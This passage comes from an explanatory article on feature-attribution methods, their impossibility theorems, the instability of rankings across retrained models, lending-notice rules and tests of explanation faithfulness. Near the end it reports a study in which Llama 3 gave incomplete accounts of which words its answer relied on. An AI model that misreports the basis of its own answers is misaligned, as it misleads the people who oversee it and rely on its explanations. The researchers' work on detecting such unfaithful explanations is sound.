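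The selected pixels also reflect the particular network more than the picture. A second network with the same design and training data but a different random start was only 26 percent accurate when shown the pixels selected for the first. An investigator therefore has to repeat the search for each model she wants to explain.

### Tests on models for bags

Models for multiple-instance learning usually accept bags of any size, so an investigator can delete instances without choosing a replacement. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) uses this to compare several ways of scoring instances. "Single" runs the model on each instance alone. "One Removed" deletes each instance from the full bag and records the change in the output. "Combined" averages the two. A fourth method, MILLI, uses the ranking from Single to choose many informative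 subsets of the bag, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results.

The table shows results for a model with attention pooling on three kinds of bags: photographs cut into segments, handwritten digits, and colorectal tissue. The scores measure how well each method ranks the true key instances near the top, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Photographs | Digits | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
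| Attention weights | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Single | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| One Removed | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Combined | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

The tissue bags follow the OR rule, and about 27 percent of their instances are witnesses. One Removed did much worse than Single on these bags because deleting one witness changes little when so many others remain. In the digit bags, the instances interact because a bag's class depends on whether it contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. An 8 is therefore evidence against the class "only a 9". Single can't show evidence against a class, and MILLI's extra runs made a large difference on the digit bags.

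These scores reflect both reliance and relevance, because they compare each ranking with the correct instance labels. The model classified only 83 percent of the tissue bags correctly, so a method could score lower for correctly showing that the model relied on the wrong cells. Early and colleagues also tested reliance more directly, by measuring how the output changed as they removed instances in ranked order. On that measure, the best methods scored much closer together.

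### Cheaper methods for long texts

A prompt for a language model can contain many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and deleting each one separately takes as many runs. Liaw and colleagues show that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt at all. Their algorithm estimates the effect of every single deletion to within an error of about ε, using on the order of

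√log(1/ε) / ε

runs. For ε = 0.01 that is roughly 200, multiplied by an unknown constant. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

This doesn't contradict the minimum for group testing, because each run returns far more than a yes or no. The investigator needs access to the model's internals to compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each token were slightly weakened. The algorithm then uses runs in random directions to estimate how far the effect of fully removing a token differs from the effect predicted by its gradient. This difference can be large for only a limited number of tokens, and the algorithm tests those directly.

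The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions among tokens have little effect. Liaw and colleagues found behavior consistent with this in a small language model with about a billion parameters. But even if we knew exactly what deleting each part on its own would do, we would miss a payment described in two places, because deleting one description leaves the other.

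Other methods choose more carefully which sets of passages to test. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier runs to decide which set to try next. Its method needed up to 30 percent fewer runs than existing methods to get results that were at least as good. The investigator must be able to see the probabilities the model assigns to its words, but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

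Finding interactions between features takes more runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features in an input with 100. The paper's own method needs about a tenth as many. It masks random sets of features, trains a collection of decision trees to predict the model's output from which features remain, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

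The reduction in runs depends on a pattern that the researchers observed in language models. When several features matter together, smaller groups of them usually matter too. In two tasks, this was true of more than 80 percent of the smaller groups checked. The pattern fails for the earlier model that flags accounts that don't balance, because neither of the two matching payments has any effect on average when the other is masked half the time. A decision tree splits on one passage at a time, so neither payment stands out as a first split, and the tree may miss the pair.

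## What do the impossibility theorems for attribution rule out?

An investigator can use a ready-made attribution method instead of planning her own runs, but two papers prove limits on what she can learn from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that she can't always use some of the most popular scores to infer how a particular model would respond to a change in its input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that the inputs that matter most can differ between models trained on the same data, so no single ranking fits them all.

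Both papers discuss loan decisions, where the inputs are numbers such as income and a lender who refuses an applicant usually has to give reasons.

### Complete and linear scores

Suppose a model scores loan applicants, and an applicant who earns $50,000 wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. An investigator who sees only the attribution scores for this applicant has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the model's output rises with income near $50,000 or that it falls.

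Bilodeau and colleagues judge her decision rule by two numbers. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models for which the second is true. If she ignores the attribution scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability τ, her specificity is 1 − τ and her sensitivity is τ, so the two add up to 1. The theorem states that, for a large class of methods, no rule based on the scores can do better:

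specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and Φ_j the score of feature j. The method compares x with a *baseline*, which is a distribution of other inputs X, such as the training data. It is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output on the baseline:

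Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].

The method is *linear* if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If f(x) = f_1(x_1) + ... + f_p(x_p), then feature j must get the score it would get if f_j were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

Φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)].

Two of the most widely used methods have both properties. SHAP computes Shapley values, and the version in the theorem fills in missing features with values from the baseline. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input to x and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

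### Opposite models with the same score

An example shows why such scores can be uninformative. Suppose a model's output depends only on income, and half of the baseline applicants earn $20,000 while the other half earn $80,000. The table gives the outputs of four such models at five incomes (in thousands of dollars). Between these incomes, each model's output is linear.

| Model | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 | Baseline average | Attribution at 50 |
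|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Near $50,000, the output rises with income in model A, falls in model B and stays the same in model C, yet income has an attribution of 0.2 in all three. Models A and D are identical between $20,000 and $55,000, but income has an attribution of zero in D. Even so, a lender that uses model D and requires an output of 0.65 would refuse the applicant at $50,000 and accept her at $55,000.

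The general proof works the same way. For any model behavior near the applicant's income and any chosen attribution, we can shift the baseline average by changing the model at incomes far from hers until income gets exactly that attribution. This requires a baseline that includes some incomes outside the region of interest and a class of models that can represent these changes, as common neural networks can. Other features can enter the model as separate terms, since linearity ensures that they don't affect the score for income.

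However, the theorem shows only that no rule works for every model in a rich class. The scores may still be informative about the models that people actually train. For a linear model, for example, the sign of the attribution shows the direction of income's effect if we know whether the applicant's income is above or below the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they show that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time. (Their proof assumes that the baseline inputs average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With every baseline input at 0.8 and n = 2, the signs would differ only about 2 percent of the time.)

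Their experiments are more relevant to practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approvals. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether attributions could predict which way the model's output moved or whether it moved a lot. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Methods that examine only the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing.

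The theorem doesn't directly apply when a lawyer deletes whole passages, because it requires features that can take many values and a passage is either present or absent. But the lawyer has a similar problem, because Shapley values don't distinguish a decision for which either of two passages is enough (OR) from one that requires both (AND).

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result. Once an investigator has defined exactly what she wants to know, she can often find out by running the model. For example, she can learn whether the applicant would get the loan with an income of $55,000 by changing the income to that amount and running the model once.

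A broader question takes more runs. Suppose income is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the investigator wants to know whether any increase of up to 0.05 would raise the output by at least 0.01. She knows that the output never changes by more than the input does. If some increase raises the output by at least 0.01, every increase that differs from it by less than 0.01 must also raise the output. Three runs at evenly spaced increases, plus one on the original input, are therefore enough to detect the effect.

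The method of Bilodeau and colleagues uses random increases instead. It never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and its chance of missing a real one approaches zero as the number of runs grows. For ten features that change together, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect at least 90 percent of the time. That estimate is too low for the worst case because they overlook effects that are largest at the edge of the range. If the effect is largest when all ten features increase by the full 0.05, random testing needs about 22 million runs. A regular grid with three values per feature is certain to find it in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs.

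Both methods need a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Without one, the output could have a narrow spike between the points tested.

### Equally good models can disagree

Running a model can settle how that model behaves, but a lender who retrains it may get a model that behaves differently. Caraker and colleagues study this problem with a measure φ_j(f) of how important feature j is to model f overall, such as the average size of its SHAP values across many applicants. They would like a ranking of features to have three properties:

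- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

Suppose that income is more important than the debt-to-income ratio in model f, while the reverse is true in model f′. Caraker and colleagues call this the *Rashomon property*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The proof then takes four steps:

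1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other. Say it puts income first.
2. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for f′ as well.
3. If it is faithful to f′, it must put the debt ratio first.
4. It can't do both. Starting with the debt ratio on top leads to the same contradiction with f.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language, but most of the conclusion follows directly from their definitions. They define a stable ranking as one that is the same for all models, so it can't match two models that disagree. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether equally good models do disagree.

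When two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping their columns leaves the overall distribution unchanged, equally accurate models can rely on different features. If a model relies more on the first feature, swapping the columns before feeding them in gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. In pictures where forks and spoons always appear together, for instance, one model can rely on the fork and another on the spoon without either making a mistake.

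This argument requires the features to be about equally useful but doesn't require them to be correlated, although the paper presents its theorem as a result about correlated features. Correlation makes the disagreement larger because it lets a model rely heavily on either feature without losing much accuracy. In data from Lending Club, a US lending company, the correlation between a borrower's age and the length of their credit history was 0.86, but the order of the two features was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

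"Complete" also means something different here than in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, where it refers to what the scores add up to. Caraker and colleagues misstate that theorem when they write that it proves completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". The theorem is about methods that have both properties, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

### How often do rankings change?

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models, which are collections of decision trees, on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They counted a data set as unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 whose order in at least 3 of the 20 models differed from their order in the rest. By this definition, 52 data sets, or 68 percent, were unstable.

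| Number of features | Data sets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 35% |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 14 | 93% |

The survey counted a data set as unstable even if only two minor features swapped places, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the "most important feature" changed in 68 percent of data sets. In a separate test on German credit data, the two features that swapped were the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone. Neither was among the four most important features.

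Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But when a data set has many pairs, the test is also likely to count at least one stable pair as unstable. By their calculation, a pair that changes order in only 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of being counted as unstable. If a data set had ten such pairs and they were independent, the chance of counting at least one as unstable would be 54 percent.

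This instability occurs in practice and can affect important features. In a data set on breast tumors, two measures of tumor size had a correlation of 0.98, and each ranked above the other in roughly half of 50 models. Rankings varied even more across neural networks trained on the same data than across the tree models, with 87 percent of all feature pairs unstable. Little of this instability came from errors in estimating SHAP values. Repeating the SHAP calculation 20 times on a single network, with different comparison inputs, left only 11 percent of pairs unstable.

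### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. A lender trains M models, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. Let D be the average difference and s its standard deviation across models. The test statistic is

Z = |D| / (s/√M),

and the lender reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. The deployed model stays the same, since the extra models serve only to explain it.

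On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the share of orderings that changed from between 16 and 19 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. The order of the two measures of tumor size still changed 30 percent of the time with 25 models, and never with 50. The result for 50 is probably misleading, because the researchers had only 50 models in total, so any average of 50 different ones would be the same. Their own formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5 percent takes about 120 models.

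A tie may therefore mean that the features are equally important, or only that the lender hasn't trained enough models to tell them apart.

### Why did this applicant not get the loan?

A lender can ask what its model used, or what any good model trained on the same data would use. Averaging attributions over models helps answer the second question but can give the wrong answer to the first.

Suppose income and the debt ratio, both measured in standard deviations from the average, predict repayment equally well and have a correlation of −0.85. Model 1 computes 0.8 × income − 0.2 × debt ratio, and model 2 computes 0.2 × income − 0.8 × debt ratio. The two models are equally accurate by symmetry, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.94. An applicant's income is one standard deviation below average, and her debt ratio is one above. The lender requires a score of at least −0.5.

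| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of income | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Contribution of debt ratio | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Score | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Score if her income were average | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Score if her debt ratio were average | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Both models lead to a refusal, but the main reason is income in model 1 and the debt ratio in model 2. Averaging across the two models gives both features a contribution of −0.5. If the lender uses model 1 and tells the applicant that the two reasons matter equally, she may reduce her debts to the average level, apply again and be refused again.

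The lender can avoid this by running the model it actually used. It should also change the inputs as they would change in real life. A 25 percent raise would reduce the applicant's debt-to-income ratio by a fifth if her debts stayed the same, so changing only income would understate the effect of the raise.

How often retraining would change the reason is less clear. Caraker and colleagues write that income could rank as the top factor in about half of retrainings and the debt ratio in the other half. But in their test on artificial credit data, the order of the two changed only 8 percent of the time, even though their correlation was 0.99.

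The reasons for individual rejections may be less stable than overall rankings. In another simulation, with five correlated kinds of income, the top reason for 43 percent of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the researchers used. The most common change was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid that change by treating both as income.

### What lenders have to tell applicants

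In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the rejection. According to the regulation's official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender's duty therefore concerns the model that made the decision, not other models it could have trained.

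Some training methods keep one of two correlated features and ignore the other. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the lender name income and the debt ratio as joint reasons whenever the two features tie in the average over models. But if the lender's model ignores the debt ratio, a notice that names it as a reason is false, no matter how stable the average is.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an accurate notice. The reasons for the same refusal may differ between two retrained models, and both can be correct because they describe different models. The lender only has to describe one of those models.

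Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem raises a different difficulty. One method the commentary accepts for choosing reasons is to name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the model adds up separate points for each factor, SHAP makes the same comparison when its baseline is all applicants. Under model D in the earlier table, a lender using this method would not name income, even though a $5,000 raise would have been enough to get the loan. The notice might still comply, since the regulation doesn't require lenders to explain how an applicant could qualify, but the listed reasons may not show her which changes would help most.

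Federal guidance on these notices has changed recently, but lenders must still give reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed lenders that use complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply on the grounds that its technology is too opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the regulation it interprets, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

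The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. None of them removes the duty to state reasons.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

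Article 13 requires a system's provider to give the businesses that use it enough information to interpret its output, including its limitations. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are a "known and foreseeable" circumstance that providers must disclose. They cite point (ii) of Article 13(3)(b), which is about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while risks to fundamental rights come under point (iii). Whether either point covers unstable explanations is open to argument. But a system's instructions describe the system in general, so it would be useful for them to warn that retraining may change whether income or the debt ratio ranks higher.

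Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in certain individual decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It doesn't require a complete ranking of features, so Caraker and colleagues' theorem doesn't make compliance impossible. A lender could report that income contributed most, or that two factors contributed equally, if that is true of the model it used.

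To support either kind of statement later, the lender has to keep the applicant's data and the exact version of the model that refused her. A retrained model may refuse her for different reasons than the original did.

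## How can a claim about the decisive part be checked?

Suppose an investigator tells the lawyer that the model flagged his document because of passage 4. She may have based this on attention weights, Shapley values or a few runs of the model, and each can point to the wrong passage. Documents don't come with a record of which passage a model relied on, so the lawyer has to test her claim indirectly.

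Researchers often check only whether an explanation looks plausible. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies of models for breast X-rays. Five judged their explanations only by plausibility, seven measured their quality on the studies' own data, and two also used outside data. None tested whether the explanations affected how doctors read the images. Similarly, pathologists approved of the heat maps in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, which color each patch of a tissue slide by its score, but the paper presents this only as qualitative evidence.

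### Comparing highlights with expert markings

In a stricter test, an expert marks the relevant region before seeing the heat map. *MedicalPatchNet*, a study of chest X-rays, uses two common measures of agreement. The *hit rate* is the share of images in which the heat map's highest point lies inside the marked region. *Intersection over union* is the area marked by both the expert and the heat map, divided by the area marked by at least one of them. If each marks 100 pixels and 50 of those overlap, the result is 50/150, or about 0.33.

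Heat maps often do poorly on such tests. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, had a hit rate of 0.41 in a benchmark cited by the mammography review. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' markings, covering seven methods and ten conditions according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape, and it did better when the model was more confident.

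Low resolution could explain part of the trouble with small abnormalities. Suppose a heat map divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. If an abnormality measures 16 by 16 pixels and the heat map highlights exactly the cell that contains it, intersection over union is only 0.25.

The harder problem is that experts mark what is relevant, while the heat map is supposed to show what the model relies on. For example, a lawyer might mark passage 4, about the payment, while the model might rely on either that passage or passage 10, the finance footer.

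| Model relies on | Method highlights | Agrees with the lawyer's marking | Right about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 4 | Passage 4 | yes | yes |
| Passage 4 | Passage 10 | no | no |
| Passage 10 | Passage 10 | no | yes |
| Passage 10 | Passage 4 | yes | no |

A mismatch can therefore mean that the method is wrong or that the model relies on the wrong passage. Agreement is ambiguous too, because some methods highlight whatever stands out in the input. Earlier research, cited in a paper by Jethani and colleagues discussed below, found that even networks with random parameters can produce acceptable-looking explanations. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for heat maps, combines the two questions. Its stated aim is to find methods that highlight what influences the model and also match human reasoning.

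A third possible reason for a mismatch is that the expert missed something. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, studied a model that predicts from slides of head and neck tumors whether the patient has human papillomavirus (HPV). They grouped the HPV-positive slides by the kinds of cells that the heat maps highlighted. In one group, the model classified many slides correctly, and a pathologist found no typical sign of the virus in five of the group's slides. The model may have found a sign that pathologists don't know about, or it may have used a shortcut. Every slide in another group came from the tonsil, a common site for tumors with HPV, so the model may have recognized the organ instead of the infection.

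Laboratory measurements can be more informative than outlines drawn by hand. The same researchers trained a model to predict the total activity of a gene in a region of breast tissue and compared its heat maps with the activity measured at each patch. For the gene FASN, heat maps from the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides. Such detailed agreement would be hard to get if the model relied on something unrelated to the gene or the heat maps misrepresented the model. But for a second gene, ERBB2, the correlations on one slide were only about 0.15, and we can't tell from the correlations alone whether the problem was in the model or the heat maps.

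### Deletion and insertion curves

An investigator can also test a heat map against the model itself. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) did this with real slides in *xMIL* because the true evidence was unknown. They removed patches in order of their scores, ran the model after each removal, and plotted its output. If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked patches first should make the output fall quickly.

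For example, suppose a document scores 0.9, with passages A, B, C and D contributing 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A method ranks them in that order. The table shows the score as the investigator deletes more passages.

| Deletion order | None deleted | One | Two | Three | All four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 |

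Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues subtract the first average from the second, which gives 0.34 here. The reverse ranking would score −0.34, and random rankings would average zero.

An *insertion curve* starts with an empty document and adds passages in order of rank, highest first. Its values are those of the bottom row, read from right to left: 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. *ReaMIL* (2026) uses such curves to find how few top-ranked patches are enough for a diagnosis. If the cut-off in the example is 0.6, two passages are enough.

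Attention weights do badly on these tests. Hense and colleagues tried several ways of ranking image patches for a transformer that predicts mutations in the gene TP53 from slides of lung tumors. When they removed the highest-ranked patches first, the model's average output was 0.94 for random rankings, 0.64 for attention and 0.24 for their own method, xMIL-LRP. xMIL-LRP works backward from the output through the network, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it.

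The 2026 study compared six methods in 60 settings, which combined ten data sets, two ways of computing patch features and three model designs. Attention was often no better than random. Single, which runs the model on each patch alone, had the best mean rank at 1.8, compared with 2.1 for the backward method, although the backward method was better for transformers.

When evidence is repeated, a correct finding can do no better than a random ranking on these curves. Suppose a ten-passage document scores 1 if it contains passage 4 or passage 8, and 0 otherwise. A method that ranks those two passages at the top gets 10/11 − 2/11, or about 0.73. Another method ranks passage 4 first and passage 8 last. Whether deletion starts from the top or the bottom of that ranking, one of the two passages stays in the document until the final deletion, so the result is 10/11 − 10/11 = 0, the same as for a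 random ranking, even though passage 4 is sufficient. The insertion curve alone would give the second method the highest possible result, because the document's score reaches 1 as soon as passage 4 is added.

The test is also partly circular. When the investigator deletes the lowest-ranked patches first, the end of the curve measures the model on only a few top-ranked patches. Single has an advantage there because it chooses its top patches by running the model on each one alone. Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient subsets is even more circular, because it builds its whole ranking from deletions. If an investigator tried every order and kept the one that scored best, that ranking would win by definition.

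A good result therefore shows that a ranking predicts how the model responds to deletions, which is what the lawyer needs if he plans to black out passages. It is weaker evidence about which parts the model relied on when given the whole input, because the shortened inputs may be unnatural. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that this problem doesn't arise for slides, since the models accept any number of patches. An earlier finding by Hense and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. One of their models scored a slide close to 0 for HPV, but scored every patch between 0.95 and 0.97 when given the patch alone.

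Image networks, which can't simply drop pixels, can produce stranger results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how well a network classified chest X-rays as researchers restored more of each image in the order given by a heat map. Restoring random pixels first scored 0.683, better than the 0.594 for heat maps made with Grad-CAM. The paper advises caution with this measure because its results didn't match what the researchers saw in the heat maps. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the measure or the researchers' visual judgment is wrong. Scattered pixels may preserve a rough version of the whole picture, which a network can use even if a person can't.

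### Planting the evidence

A researcher can test an attribution method on inputs where she knows the decisive part in advance because only that part is related to the label. For example, she could take ordinary documents and flip a coin for each. For heads, she labels the document positive and inserts the line "Reference: north"; for tails, she labels it negative and inserts "Reference: south". Nothing else in the document is related to the label. She then trains a model on these documents and checks whether the method highlights the inserted line.

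This works only if the model actually uses the line. If it labels half of new documents correctly, it is guessing, and a method that highlights some other passage may be right. Suppose the model uses the line in a share u of documents and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

u + (1 − u)/2.

If accuracy is 90 percent, u is 80 percent, so in one document out of five the output did not rely on the inserted line. The investigator can identify these documents by changing only "north" to "south" and running the model again. Raff and Holt made a similar check when they moved the poison instances from negative to positive bags.

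Hense and colleagues planted evidence in bags of handwritten digits. Two of their tasks use the earlier rules about 8s and 9s and about consecutive digits. In the third, a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. The table shows results for a transformer. The last four columns show how well each method separated digits that support a class from digits that count against it, where 1 is a perfect score.

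| Task | Model's AUC on bags | Random scores | Attention | Single | xMIL-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8s and 9s | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Two sets of digits | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Consecutive digits | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Attention did poorly partly because its weights can't show evidence against a class. Single did best on the task with two sets of digits, where each digit always counts the same way.

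The expected answers in the table come from the rule the researchers used to label the bags, so they show what the model relied on only to the extent that it learned the same rule. Whether it did is least certain for the consecutive digits, where its AUC was lowest.

Tests with planted evidence also use a model trained for the purpose, not the model that flagged the lawyer's document. A method that finds a conspicuous reference line may still miss a subtle combination of passages. Researchers can instead plant evidence in the inputs of the finished model. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) describes HIPPO, a method that modifies patches of tissue in a slide to see how a model with attention pooling responds. If a model clears a healthy slide but flags it after someone adds a patch of tumor, the patch caused the change on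 that slide.

### Explanations that carry the answer in what they highlight

Another way to check an explanation is to hide everything it doesn't highlight and see whether the label can still be predicted. An explanation can pass this test while highlighting nothing useful. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example. A program reads a patient's full record to decide between pneumonia and a common cold. If pneumonia is likely, it highlights the patient's height, and otherwise it highlights the patient's hair color. Anyone who knows this rule can tell the program's diagnosis from which feature it highlights, although neither height nor hair color has anything to do with pneumonia.

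Training can produce such codes without anyone intending it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues studied methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses which parts to reveal, and a predictor guesses the label from those parts. Training rewards correct guesses and, in most of these methods, small selections. The easiest solution is for the selector to work out the label and signal it through which parts it reveals. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, one revealed pixel is enough, since each of the ten possible digits can have its own position.

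To detect this, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a predictor trained on images with randomly hidden pixels. The positions of the visible pixels then carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. The table shows how accurately each method's own predictor and EVAL-X identified handwritten digits from the pixels the method selected.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
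|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X revealed a single pixel per image, and EVAL-X's accuracy with that pixel was barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy at recognizing an enlarged heart fell from 75 percent with its own predictor to 54 percent with EVAL-X, when guessing would give about 50 percent. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the highlighted parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, which trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, had the best average rank at 1.08, and L2X had the worst at 3.57.

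Puli and colleagues then showed that EVAL-X can also be fooled. By their definition, an explanation *encodes* when the choice of what to highlight gives information about the label beyond the highlighted values:

P(label | values, choice) ≠ P(label | values).

Their example has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c = 1, the label has a 90 percent chance of equaling a. If c = 0, it has the same chance of equaling b. An explanation highlights a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The value of a alone predicts the label 70 percent of the time, because a is the relevant input only half of the time. Someone who also knows that a is highlighted only when c = 1 can predict the label 90 percent of the time, because the choice of highlight depends on c, even though c itself is never highlighted.

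ROAR, a widely used test, hides the highlighted part and trains a new model on what remains. The explanation scores well if the new model predicts poorly. In the example, hiding a when c = 1 leaves only b and c, which carry no information about the label, so the explanation gets the best possible result. A related test called FRESH fails in the same way. Jethani and colleagues point out that training a new model on only the highlighted parts doesn't help either, because the new model can learn the code.

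EVAL-X scores explanations on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect and guessing between two equally likely labels gives −0.69. Highlighting c together with the input it points to scores about −0.33, the best possible result. But if the explanation may include only one input, the encoding explanation scores about −0.44, while always highlighting c scores −0.69. EVAL-X therefore gives a non-encoding explanation the higher score when there is no limit on length, but it can score an encoding one higher when explanations have to be short.

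Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts from the EVAL-X score a penalty proportional to how much information the choice of highlight adds about the label. They tested it on images made of four patches, with colors on the left and pictures of cats or dogs on the right. The label depends on the top animal if the top color is blue and on the bottom animal if it is red. Higher scores are better in every column, and the first two explanations are honest.

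| What the explanation highlights | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that the color points to | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the predicted label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

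Only STRIPE-X ranked both honest explanations above all three encoding ones. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when it had to choose a single patch, it produced the third explanation in the table, an encoding one, for every image. STRIPE-X depends on trained models to estimate the probabilities, so it can penalize an honest explanation if those estimates are poor.

Language models' explanations of their own answers can conceal evidence in the same way. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence said either that this was all or that the reader should swap the adjectives. They asked the model to choose the adjective that gave the reviewer's opinion of the movie and to list all the words it had based its choice on. In more than 70 percent of cases, the model chose the correct adjective but left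 out the second sentence, which determined the correct choice. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered.

### Chest X-rays that reveal their hospital

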